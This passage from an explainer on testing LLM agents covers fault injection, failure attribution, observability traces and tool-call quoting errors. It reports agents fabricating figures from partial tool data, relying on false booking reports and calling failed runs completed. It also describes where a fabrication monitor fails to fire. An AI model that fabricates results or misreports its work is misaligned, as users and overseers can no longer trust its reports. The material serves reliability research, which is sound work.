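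They called an answer fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The table gives the results for some of the faults and for all nine together.

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
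| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Locked database | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |
| All nine faults | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 fabricated least, in 5.5% of runs, and the smaller Llama model most, in 25.9%. Claude Haiku found the correct answer nearly as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated in 19.0% of runs. None of the four is a current flagship model, so the rates may not apply to the best agents. The 17.3% may also include wrong answers that the agents would have given even without a fault.

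A further experiment by Kaynar and colleagues avoids that problem by keeping the tool and the moment of the fault the same and changing only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool said the data was unavailable. Kaynar and colleagues conclude that agents accept plausible data when they first see it and build on it, rather than inventing answers after repeated failures. The traces support this, because agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in only 7.0% of runs.

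Missing data can also lead to unsupported actions. In one experiment, *From Evidence to Action* withheld a record that an agent needed to justify an action such as a refund. The three agents tested acted less often without the record, but they still acted in 46.5–53.5% of completed runs.

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that combines a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with ordinary code. Once an error appears in the trace, the model reviews each step and can send the agent a correction. Before the agent submits its answer, the code checks whether the stated values appear in any tool output and recalculates totals from the retrieved rows. If the check fails, the agent may revise its answer once. An earlier version of the monitor asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected 39 correct answers along with 46 wrong ones.

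The monitor cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. It helped much less with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It never acted in 224 of those 324 runs, because it responds only to visible errors and partial data doesn't produce one. The final check couldn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows agrees with those rows. Telling the agents not to invent values didn't improve results on partial data. If the tool reported how many rows the complete result should contain, both the agent and the monitor could check for missing rows.

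### How far judges agree on what went wrong

Kaynar and colleagues first tried to sort runs by kind of behaviour, such as retrying in a loop, drifting from the goal or fabricating. They gave 216 runs to two judge models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the same category for only 67% of them (kappa 0.58). The judges then compared each final answer with the known correct one and marked it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. They agreed on 94% of the runs (kappa 0.91).

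Kappa allows for chance agreement, so having fewer categories doesn't by itself explain the improvement. A run may contain both a retry loop and a drift from the goal, and the judge has to decide which matters more. When the answer is known, the judge has much less to decide. Similarly, Baek and colleagues' judges did well on narrow facts, while Advani's struggled to say whether a whole task was complete. Still, two models from the same company may share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't prove that they are right. Known answers are also mostly available only in purpose-built tests, not in daily operation.

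Even when judges agree that an agent used false data, they may not know whether to blame the model. The error is clearly the model's only if the agent had already seen evidence against the data. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fault in which an airline's booking tool reported a successful change but left the booking as it was. The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs, for example by telling the customer that the flight had changed. In 57 of those 101 runs, it never saw the unchanged booking, and in 27 it saw the booking only after relying on the report. It saw the booking beforehand in the other 17, which are the only clear model errors. The paper also found that automated methods could detect that an agent had relied on false data but could not reliably find the step where it first did so.

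### Changing the interface and keeping the model

An injected fault makes one component misbehave, so a failure that follows is not purely an interaction failure. Injecting the fault tests whether the rest of the system detects and contains it. To learn whether the interface between the model and its tools causes failures, a tester can change only the interface and keep the model and the fault the same.

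Suppose the refund function pays the $80 but the network loses its reply. The model sees a timeout, just as it would if the payment had never gone through. If the payment did go through, trying again costs the shop another $80. If it didn't, giving up leaves the customer without her money. Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls this operational ambiguity and defines it formally. Let Γ(h) be what the interface shows after a history h, and let A(h) be the set of next actions that are safe after h. Two histories h and h′ are ambiguous if

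Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅.

The two situations look the same in words, but no action is safe in both, so no model, however capable, can be sure of choosing correctly. The definition no longer applies if the shop has a way to look up past refunds, because checking first is safe in both situations. The model can also safely try again if the refund function is idempotent, which here means that each request carries an identifier and the function ignores any identifier it has already processed.

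Wang tested interfaces with and without such features on Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol. In each pair of runs, the task, the underlying service, the fault and the model were the same. With the better interface:

- duplicate effects after a lost reply fell by 56.9 percentage points (95% interval 37.5 to 76.4);
- unsafe changes, made after a record had gone out of date or the agent had lost its permission, fell by 50.0 points;
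- false claims about the outcome fell by 27.8 points when the agent could verify the result.

Only the interface changed, so it must have caused these differences. A double refund after a lost reply is also an interaction failure in the strict sense, because the refund function carried out each request correctly, networks sometimes lose messages, and retrying after a timeout is usually sensible. The model still mattered for some outcomes. For example, verification made no difference to false claims by GPT-5.6 Sol, which already reported its results cautiously.

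Wang chose tasks and faults that the better interfaces were designed to handle, so the size of the effects does not show how often such failures happen in practice. Before the main tests, Wang checked the failure detectors on runs with known violations, so broken detectors do not explain the counts of zero. The pattern held when Wang repeated the safety tests with a persistent database. The weaker interfaces led to nine duplicate effects and three unsafe changes, and the better ones led to none. But Wang worked alone and used simulated services, and real payment systems may behave differently.

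He and colleagues found a similar effect with the false booking report. They removed a cue that prompted agents to reread the booking after changing it. Across 115 matched pairs of runs, agents reread the booking in 61 runs with the cue and 18 without it, and relied on the false report in 76 runs with the cue and 115 without it.

Harnesses also make a difference, though a smaller one in ordinary use. *From Evidence to Action* compares five models on the same 570 tasks, each in its own company's harness and in a shared one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 4.4 points higher in its company's harness than in the shared one, while GLM-5.2 scored 6.8 points lower. The other three models showed no clear difference.

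### What a success rate can show about interaction

Suppose a refund takes ten steps, and each succeeds 99% of the time when tested alone. If the steps fail independently, the whole run should succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90% of the time, but suppose the shop measures a success rate of only 70% for whole runs.

Even if one step's failure makes another's more likely, that alone can't explain the result. However the failures are connected, the chance that at least one of the ten steps fails is no more than the sum of their failure rates, which is 10%. The run would therefore succeed at least 90% of the time. If the true success rate is 70%, either the steps do worse in the full run than they did alone, or the run can fail even when every step passes its test.

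If every step passes but the run still fails, the failure is an interaction failure, like the stray email. An interaction may also be the cause when steps do worse in the full run than in separate tests, for instance if one component passes on a record that the next one misreads. But the separate tests may have been too easy. Ten independent steps with an average success rate of 96.5% will all succeed in only about 70% of runs. To tell these explanations apart, an engineer can score each step inside the full run before testing the components separately.

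Small samples can also produce the gap. If the true success rate is 90%, ten runs will give seven or fewer successes about 7% of the time. The 99% figure may also be wrong. One failure in 100 tests is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 5.4%, and ten independent steps that each fail at that rate would all succeed only 57% of the time.

In ToolRobustBench, Zheng and colleagues combined two disturbances and found average success of 44.8% at medium strength. Success was 62.1% with only the more harmful disturbance and averaged 75.4% across the two applied separately, which implies about 88.7% for the milder one. If the two acted independently, combined success would be roughly 0.621 × 0.887, or 55%. The measured rate is about ten points lower, which suggests some interaction. At heavy strength, the same calculation predicts 21%, and the measured rate was 20.0%. These estimates are approximate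 because they multiply averages over different models and pairs of disturbances. Zheng and colleagues compare the combination with the more harmful disturbance alone, which makes the drop look more surprising than it is.

### How many runs a rare failure needs

Suppose the shop tests 300 refunds and no confirmation goes to the wrong person. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.0099, so the 95% upper bound is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick approximation of this bound.

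A 1% bound may be good enough for a badly worded reply, which the shop can correct, but far too high for an email that nobody can recall. A shop that sends 10,000 confirmations a month could pass the test and still send 100 of them to strangers. To bring the bound down to one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Many published results are based on far fewer runs. In He and colleagues' tests of the false booking report, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected the unchanged booking in time in none of 30 runs, for which they give a 95% interval of 0% to 11%.

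The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Running 30 tasks ten times each gives less information than running 300 different tasks, because an agent may handle the same task the same way every time. If the failure detector catches only half of the failures, the upper bound doubles to about 2%.

Fault injection can reduce the number of runs needed. The rate of double refunds caused by lost replies is the rate of lost replies multiplied by the chance that the agent pays twice after one. The shop can estimate the first number from its server logs and the second by injecting lost replies in tests. If one reply in 1,000 gets lost, and 300 tests with a lost reply produce no double refund, the upper bound on the rate of double refunds caused by lost replies is about one in 100,000 refunds. Without fault injection, reaching the same bound would have taken about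 300,000 runs. The bound doesn't cover double refunds with other causes.

### Failures that no tester thought of

The method's main limit is that it finds only failures that follow from the disturbances its designers chose. The stray email shows the difficulty, because it happened without any fault. A tester could have provoked it with an ordinary variation, such as an order delivered to a friend, but only if they had thought to test orders bought as presents.

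A list of disturbances that works well for testing one agent may miss the important ones for another. Xu and colleagues found that changes to the written procedures did the most damage on APEX-Agents, while missing information in the user's request did the most damage on Toolathlon. ToolRobustBench covers only single calls to simulated tools, and Zheng and colleagues note that real services also have logins, rate limits and lasting side effects.

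Testers can choose test cases less arbitrarily. A grid like Xu and colleagues' makes them consider every combination of source and type of error. A hazard analysis such as STPA starts from the losses they want to avoid, so it can lead them to ordinary situations as well as faults. Past incidents also suggest cases. After the PocketOS deletion, for example, a tester might leave an unrelated access token in a file and watch whether the agent uses it. None of these methods guarantees a complete list.

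Some protections work without knowing what caused the failure. An idempotent refund function prevents a second payment whether the repeated request came from a lost reply, a restarted harness or an impatient customer. The harness must still reuse the same identifier, because the function would treat a request with a new one as a new refund.

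## Attributing a failure to a step and a component

Failure attribution is the task of using the trace of a failed run to identify the component responsible and the decisive step, where that component caused the failure. A tester who injects a fault already knows where the problem started, but when an agent fails by itself, an engineer has only the trace and must work backwards from the bad outcome.

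In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) formally define the task and introduce Who&When, a dataset of failed runs for testing automated methods. They assume that exactly one component acts at each step. An attribution method takes a trace τ and returns a pair (i, t), where i is the component and t is the step.

### Two definitions of the decisive step

Let F(τ) = 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run that results from correcting the mistake at step t. The decisive step in Who&When is

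t* = min { t : F(τ) = 1 and F(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. When correcting step t, Zhang and colleagues leave the earlier steps unchanged and adjust the later ones to make them correct. Taken literally, this makes the first mistake in any run decisive, however trivial, because correcting it leaves a run with no mistakes, which succeeds. The definition is more useful if the later components react to the correction as they normally would, and the examples below assume this.

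Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use another definition for their dataset, TraceElephant. Let τ≤t be the first t steps of the run, C(τ≤t) the set of ways in which it could feasibly continue, and ⊕ the joining of the two parts. Then

t* = min { t : F(τ≤t ⊕ c) = 1 for every c in C(τ≤t) }.

The decisive step is the earliest step after which failure is inevitable. Language models' outputs vary, so a lucky recovery is often possible until very late in a run. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a mistake as recoverable as long as a later component has the explicit job of catching it. If that component misses the mistake, the miss is the decisive step.

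Suppose the shop uses one agent to write replies and another to check them. A customer asks how long the warranty on her headphones lasts. At step 3, the writer invents a two-year warranty, although the warranty in the shop's policy is one year. At step 5, the checker, which is supposed to compare each draft with the policy, approves the reply, and the harness sends it.

Correcting either step 3 or step 5 would have prevented the failure, because a correct check at step 5 would have returned the draft. Who&When uses the earlier step and attributes the failure to the writer at step 3. TraceElephant's definition attributes it to the checker at step 5, because the run was still recoverable after step 3. If the shop had no checker, both definitions would attribute the failure to step 3.

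A developer usually gains more by repairing step 5, because language models sometimes invent facts regardless of their instructions, and a better checker would catch invented facts from any earlier step. Repairing step 3 is better if the writer had an avoidable reason to guess, for instance because the harness never gave it the policy.

Step 3 is the better starting point for assigning blame because it shows who introduced the false statement. Under TraceElephant's rule, if two companies had supplied the agents, the writer's supplier would escape blame just because the other company's product missed the mistake. If the checker were a person with a few seconds to approve each draft, that person would take the blame for a statement the software made up.

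Blame also depends on what each party had a duty to do. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of agents and robots, follows negligence law and separately reports the duty, its breach, whether the breach affected the outcome, and the harm. In the warranty example, both agents breached a duty and both breaches affected the outcome.

Papers sometimes mix these definitions. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) defines the decisive step as the point where failure becomes unrecoverable, but tests its method on Who&When Pro, a newer dataset whose labels mark errors that researchers injected. If the researchers had injected the invented warranty, a method that answered "step 5" would satisfy the paper's definition but be marked wrong. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) reduces this confusion by distinguishing where a fault originates, takes effect, first becomes visible, and causes later symptoms.

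### How Who&When was built

Who&When contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. The tasks come from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks of questions that require searching the web, reading files or calculating. The CaptainAgent algorithm assembled a team of agents for each of 126 runs, which have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps.

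Three experts spent 84 hours in total on the labels. Each first labelled a third of the logs and marked doubtful cases, which made up 15–30% of each expert's labels. The three then discussed these cases until they agreed. Finally, each checked that another expert's labels followed the same standards.

The labelling guidelines differ from the formal definition. Under them, the experts first chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, then looked for the decisive step among that agent's actions. If one agent made a small error and another later made a worse one, the experts would choose the later error, even if correcting either would have saved the run. The labels also record the experts' judgement of what a correction would have done, rather than the results of new runs.

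### Three ways to read a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of having a language model find the decisive step:

- All at once: the model reads the whole log and names the agent and step. It can use late evidence to recognise an early mistake, but often struggles to pinpoint one step in a long text.
- Step by step: the model reads the log one step at a time, judges whether the newest step contains a mistake, and stops at the first "yes". It never sees the later evidence, and one false alarm ends the search. If it wrongly flagged 5% of sound steps, it would reach step 30 without a false alarm only about 23% of the time.
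- By halving: the model chooses the half of the log that seems to contain the mistake, then divides that half again until one step is left. A wrong choice discards the right step for good. A log of 128 steps needs seven choices, so even if each were right 90% of the time independently, the search would succeed only 48% of the time.

The methods also differ in how much text the model processes. Reading all at once processes the log once, and halving processes roughly twice as much text. Reading step by step repeats the earlier steps in each prompt, so a 50-step log can require the model to process 1,275 steps' worth of text. On the Magentic-One logs, reading all at once used an average of about 17,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), halving used 35,000 and reading step by step used 88,000.

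The table gives the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o when it also received the correct answer to the original task. "Short" refers to the CaptainAgent logs and "long" to the Magentic-One logs.

| Method | Agent, short | Agent, long | Step, short | Step, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
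| By halving | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading the whole log at once was best at finding the agent, while reading step by step was slightly better than repeatedly halving the log at finding the step. Without the task's correct answer, the step-by-step method's accuracy at finding the step in short logs fell to 15.3%, which is below chance. Zhang and colleagues' headline figures, 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, are averages for the best method in each case over short and long logs, with and without the answer. This ranking of methods may not hold on other data, since reading the whole log at once located steps better than the other two methods on Chen and colleagues' traces.

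Combining methods raised step accuracy on long logs somewhat, to 12.3%. The model first picked an agent based on the whole log and then examined only that agent's steps, which used about 149,000 tokens. In the longest logs (93 to 130 steps), all three basic methods found almost no decisive steps.

An inexact answer can still save an engineer some reading. The method that reads the whole log at once came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of the long logs. All three methods correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of failure across the long logs, so they may help a developer decide which component to examine first even when they can't explain a particular run.

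### Later results

Later methods break the task into smaller judgements. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced one that needs no additional training. A model first lists everything in the log that looks wrong, including minor slips. It then draws a graph of which steps led to which. It draws an arrow from one step to another only if the first came earlier, the second would not have happened without it, and the first was enough to cause the second. The model then uses the graph to propose a decisive step.

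DCFA then examines the neighbouring steps in the graph. A model writes a corrected version of the log and predicts the final answer if only the first i steps had been correct. DCFA compares this prediction with the true answer and calculates how much the similarity S improves when step i joins the corrected ones:

ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1).

The search moves to neighbouring steps with a positive score, and a model chooses the decisive step from those the search finds. The corrections are hypothetical, because the procedure never reruns the original agents. It also needs the true answer, which an engineer investigating a failure in daily operation may not have.

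In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (October 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues simply prompted newer models to find the decisive step. The table compares step accuracy on Who&When.

| Method and model | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, GPT-4o | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Step by step, GPT-5 | 27.8% | 13.8% |
| DCFA, average of six models | 44.8% | 20.7% |
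| DCFA, GPT-5 | 47.6% | 24.1% |
| Direct prompting, GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Direct prompting, Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Direct prompting, Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |

Accuracy has improved a lot since 2025, but the best methods miss about half of the decisive steps in short logs and most of those in long ones. Finding the agent responsible is easier, and Claude Opus 5 named the right one in 82.1% of long logs and 66.7% of short ones.

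With the same models, DCFA beat ECHO, the strongest earlier method, by an average of 12.5 percentage points on short logs and 4.0 on long ones. The gain on the 58 long logs amounts to only two or three more correct answers. The reported gain of "up to 8.27%" is the mean of the two differences. Examining neighbouring steps raised accuracy across both sets from 30.1% to 32.7%, but increased the time per log from 32 to 300 seconds.

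The results for the newest models rest on even fewer logs. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 short and 28 long logs, so Claude Opus 4.8 found 11 of 28 decisive steps in the long logs and Opus 5 found 10. The 95% interval for 11 of 28 is about 24% to 58%. Who&When has been public since 2025, so its answers may have been in the training data of some newer models.

Scores from different papers are not always comparable either. Wang and colleagues had to write their own version of ECHO, which scored 16.7% on long logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 26.8% for ECHO on the same logs. This 10.1-point difference is larger than DCFA's measured advantage over ECHO.

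Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models' internal activations contain information about a failure that is missing from their answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify the decisive step from the activations of seven small open models. On short logs, the probes identified 36.5–47.6% of the steps, while the models' own answers were correct for at most 23.8%. They then strengthened the connection between the parts of each model that attended to the decisive step and the parts that produced the answer. This usually improved the models' answers, although on short logs the answers mostly remained less accurate than the probes.

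Zheng and colleagues conclude that models encode information that they fail to express in their answers. The probes' success is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the probes learned from labelled examples. They could have picked up patterns in the dataset, such as which agents the experts usually blamed, that a model without such training would not have learned. Capability does seem to matter on long logs, where the best small model found 3 of the 28 steps and the large commercial models found between 7 and 11, although Zheng and colleagues describe the commercial models as only modestly better.

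To get more data, some researchers create failures themselves. *AgenTracer* (2025) injects faults into successful runs and labels the injected step as decisive if the run then fails. It also corrects steps in failed runs to see which correction makes them succeed. It trains a small attribution model on over 2,000 examples from these two procedures. Who&When Pro applies a similar idea on a larger scale, with 12,326 runs containing injected errors, according to *CatchBench* (2026).

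Researchers know where a failure began if they injected the error themselves, but injected errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because methods already solve nearly all of them. *BLADE* (2026) removes information left over from the dataset's construction that would reveal where the error was. High scores on injected errors therefore don't show that a method can explain natural failures.

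### When one step is not enough

In the warranty example, the failure needed both the invention at step 3 and the missed check at step 5, so correcting either step would have prevented it. Attributing the failure to step 3 means only that this was the earliest step where a correction would have worked. It doesn't mean that step 3 contributed more than step 5 or that step 5 was correct.

A single label is harder to assign when either of two errors is enough to make the reply wrong. Suppose there is no checker, and the writer invents the warranty at step 3 and a returns address at step 4. Correcting one error still leaves the other, so no step meets Who&When's definition. Under TraceElephant's definition, the label would go to step 3 if no later step could remove the first error, but the run would still fail if a developer repaired only that step.

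Wang and colleagues handle this case by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. In their example, agents had to find the missing character in a short program. At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the programming language. At step 9, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking them, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution from them. The system answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick. According to Wang and colleagues, correcting step 12 would have helped most, though correcting step 8 or 9 would also have helped without fully resolving the failure. DCFA therefore chose step 12, which matched the experts' label.

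"Helped" is hard to define when an answer is either right or wrong. DCFA measures how similar the predicted and correct answers are in meaning, which is a poor measure of how close an agent came to finding a single character. Its score also depends on the order of the errors. If an answer becomes right only after two errors are corrected, the similarity may rise only when the later one is corrected, so that error gets all the credit. This may partly explain why step 12, the last of the three errors, scores highest.

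Some methods therefore allow a failure to be attributed to more than one component or party. *POIROT* (2026) records whether each of seven components in a simulated rehabilitation clinic was at fault, so it can name two at once. Du and Chen assign each party a degree of responsibility and check it by rerunning the system.

Experts also disagree about whether a step was wrong at all. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently reviewed 289 logs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure. They differed in up to about 60% of cases, often because they had different ideas of a good plan. For instance, one expected an agent to search the web first, while another saw nothing wrong with starting by writing code. The researchers keep all the answers and rank the steps by how many experts marked them, so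 that developers can begin with the steps that all the experts consider faulty.

Some researchers argue that earlier studies made models look worse than they are by accepting only one answer. When they sampled a model several times, its answers covered many of the experts' views. A single label does reject some reasonable answers, but allowing several guesses and several correct answers makes a match more likely by chance. Newer models also score considerably higher against Who&When's single labels, so the labels alone can't explain the poor results of 2025.

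An interaction failure can occur without any component making a mistake, which makes it harder to attribute. Who&When's guidelines require experts to name one agent even if none made an obvious mistake. Du and Chen report that model judges likewise always assigned blame in genuine accidents, whereas their own system assigned none. For the shop's stray email, an attribution method would probably identify the model at the step where it copied the friend's address, since a different address would have prevented the leak. A developer would do better to label the address field clearly or have the harness check the recipient, but the unclear label and the missing check are not steps in the trace.

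## Observability: what the record must contain

Observability is how fully a run's records let someone reconstruct what happened inside it. To explain the shop's stray email, for example, an engineer has to know what the model had read when it chose the address. Logging only means writing records. If the shop's log lists a time and a status for every email but no recipient, nobody can find the leak in it. Monitoring means reading records while the system runs, so that a person or a program can raise an alarm.

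A model's own explanation of what it did is no substitute for such records, since agents' closing reports are often false.

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring tool for multi-agent systems that separates these activities into layers. One layer logs when each agent starts and finishes, every model call and every tool use. Another looks for anomalies with an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and reproduce it. The autoencoder is trained on logs of normal runs, and the layer raises an alarm when it reproduces the features of a new run poorly. These features include durations, token counts and the content of the agents' messages. In the last layer, one language model classifies the anomaly or dismisses it as harmless, and another looks for the agent that introduced it.

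The method assumes that failures look unusual. The run with the stray email used the normal tools in the normal order, so this kind of monitor would probably miss it. Solomon and colleagues also acknowledge that the tool detects missing or incorrect verification only indirectly, for instance through a change in the number of tokens. The recipient check from the hazard analysis would catch the leak, but only if the record contains the recipient.

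### The fields a trace needs

The table lists what an engineer needs to reconstruct a run and compares it with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call, with its start, end and named attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines the attributes for agents, and the last column describes them as of April 2026.

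| Field | What it would show about the stray email | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to each model call | The friend's address, labelled "contact email" | Optional |
| Outputs of each model call | The email call with the wrong recipient | Optional |
| Identity of each component | Which agent and which model produced the call | Names, identifiers and versions, where available |
| Tool arguments and results | The recipient, the text and the reply "sent" | Optional as part of the messages; tool use also has its own span |
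| Configuration and permissions | The tool descriptions and the lack of any limit on recipients | Model settings and, optionally, tool descriptions; nothing on permissions or approvals |
| Links between delegated tasks | Who passed the task on, if a separate agent sends the emails | Spans can be nested, but no attribute describes what one agent authorised another to do |

The conventions cover most of the fields, but software that follows them leaves out message content unless a developer enables it. The only fields the conventions always require are the operation type and the model's provider, plus the error type if the operation failed. By default, a trace of the stray email might therefore show several successful model calls and their token counts, but not the recipient.

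The conventions also lack an attribute for permissions, so a trace of the PocketOS deletion could follow them completely without recording that the token gave access to the whole account. Developers can add their own attributes, but other companies' analysis software won't be able to interpret them.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including new conventions for MCP and for whole workflows. The conventions have since moved to a separate repository, which had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to the software vendor TrueFoundry (2026). A team that wants to compare traces over several months should also record which version of the conventions each trace follows.

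### TraceElephant: what missing inputs cost

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant partly to measure how much an incomplete record hinders failure attribution. The logs in Who&When contain what the agents wrote but not each agent's full input. After examining the failures in Who&When, they judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them from such logs.

Their formal model explains why. At step t, component a(t) receives an input xₜ and produces an output yₜ. The harness assembles the input from the history of the run so far, hₜ₋₁, by some procedure φ:

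xₜ = φ(hₜ₋₁).

An output-only log contains the y's, but a reader can't work out xₜ from them if φ shortens or drops earlier messages. In the warranty example, such a log shows that the writer invented a two-year warranty, but not whether the shop's policy was in the writer's context. If the policy was there, the model ignored it, but if it was missing, the engineer should look at the harness.

Chen and colleagues ran three systems a total of 380 times and kept the 220 runs that failed. CaptainAgent failed in 85 of 147 runs and Magentic-One in 91 of 149. These two systems also produced the Who&When logs. SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software, failed in 44 of 84 runs.

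Chen and colleagues recorded the runs by placing a proxy between each system and its language model. The proxy forwarded and stored every request and response, so the agents' code didn't need to change. Where it could observe tool use, it also stored each tool's name, arguments, result and status. The researchers added metadata about the run as a whole, including the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design and code.

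Three annotators, each with at least a year's experience of building multi-agent systems, labelled the responsible component and the decisive step. They worked in much the same three rounds as the experts who labelled Who&When. Krippendorff's alpha for the independent first-round labels was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Even experts with complete traces often chose different steps. Chen and colleagues say they divided the runs among the annotators but do not report how many runs received more than one independent label, so it is unclear how many runs the agreement figures cover.

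GPT-4o then had to attribute the failures with parts of the record withheld. It either read everything it was given at once or saw the outputs first and opened individual steps as needed.

| Record | Component, all at once | Step, all at once | Component, on demand | Step, on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 62% | 28% | 66% | 30% |
| Without metadata | 55% | 21% | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 54% | 18% | 56% | 19% |
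| Without either | 51% | 16% | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that full traces improved step accuracy by 76% in relative terms. Accuracy rose from about 17% to 30%, or roughly 29 more correct answers in 220 runs. The relative gain for components was 22%.

Withholding the inputs lowered step accuracy by 11 points and withholding the metadata lowered it by 7, but withholding both lowered it by only 13. The inputs and metadata probably overlap, because an agent's prompt appears in both. If a team can store only one of them, the inputs are the better choice.

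The experiment shows that inputs help, but the gain may differ for other models because Chen and colleagues report these comparisons only for GPT-4o. Even with a full trace, most decisive steps are not found. In Magentic-One's runs, accuracy was 8% when the decisive step fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early planning mistake may leave no visible sign until something fails much later. In that case, the record includes the mistaken step but nothing to show that it was wrong.

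### Calls that change on the way to the tool

A tool may also receive something different from what the model wrote. Suppose the shop's harness sends emails by building a command for Bash, a program that runs text commands, and puts the message in double quotes. Bash reads "$8" as a variable, which is empty here, so "Your refund of $80 is on its way" reaches the customer as "Your refund of 0 is on its way". The trace contains the model's correct text and the result "sent".

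*Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) studies such changes and calls the property they violate intent-execution correspondence. "Intent" here means the action that the model's call denotes according to the tool's description, regardless of what the user wanted. If the model enters the wrong recipient and the tool sends the email to that recipient, intent and execution still correspond.

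A shell command passes through five stages, or hops. The harness packages the call, a wrapper prepares it for the shell, the shell interprets it, the operating system passes the arguments to a program, and the program reads them. Let a be the action the model's call denotes and rᵢ the action that the receiver at hop i understands. The call corresponds if rᵢ = a at every hop. If not, the hop to repair first is

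min { i : rᵢ ≠ a }.

Running a recorded command again could repeat its effects, so Yang and colleagues measured correspondence without executing anything:

1. They kept the harness's way of launching commands but replaced the program that would run the command with a "witness", which only reports what it received.
2. They compared the sent and received versions with the receiver's own parser, the software that interprets the text. Comparing the text itself is unreliable, because differently written commands can mean the same thing. In their test, it wrongly flagged 15 of 35 unchanged calls.
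3. If the original call had produced an error, they checked whether the model's text was valid. Invalid text meant a model error. If valid text arrived changed, they attributed the error to the path. If it arrived intact and started a further interpreter, they attributed the error to that later stage.

They applied this to 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions on Windows by six developers at one company. Of these calls, 11,982 contained features that might trigger a change, such as code or long text. Of those, 1,199 changed, which is 10.0% of the calls with such features and about 2.5% of all calls. Among calls with such features made through Claude Code's Bash tool, 12.0% changed. The most common change in the Bash tool calls merged pairs of backslashes, and 80.7% of the commands altered this way ran without any reported error.

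The rates depend heavily on the platform and on how people use the agents. On Windows, only 7 of 657 calls with such features changed for two developers from outside the company. On Linux, harnesses that passed the command to the shell as a single argument changed none of more than 160,000 calls, but harnesses that typed or rewrote the command changed some. All ten harnesses in the study changed a call in at least one setting, as did 10 of 22 MCP servers.

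Such changes can mislead anyone who reads only the trace. Yang and colleagues had two people label 117 failed calls by cause and kept the 102 on which they agreed. The path had caused 56 of these failures. A language model given each full transcript at once, a method from Who&When, attributed 97 of the 102 failures to the agent's model and none to the path. The witness protocol identified 54 of the 56 path failures and wrongly attributed one other failure to the path. Its Cohen's kappa with the human labels was 0.77. In a separate sample of 115 pairs of sent and received calls, it always matched the human labels on whether the action had changed.

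The comparison somewhat favours the protocol because it leaves out the cases on which people disagreed. The judge was also an older model, Qwen2.5-72B. A stronger model might recognise familiar quoting problems from an error message, but it couldn't detect a change that left no mark in the transcript.

The agents' own reports don't fill the gap either. In a benchmark that Yang and colleagues built around these changes, agents described 665 of 949 failed runs as completed. A trace can record the changes by storing each call twice, once as the model wrote it and once as the tool received it. When the two versions differ, the cause may be an interaction failure, because the wrapper and the shell can together alter the text even when each follows its own rules for quotation marks.

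### The Hugging Face incident

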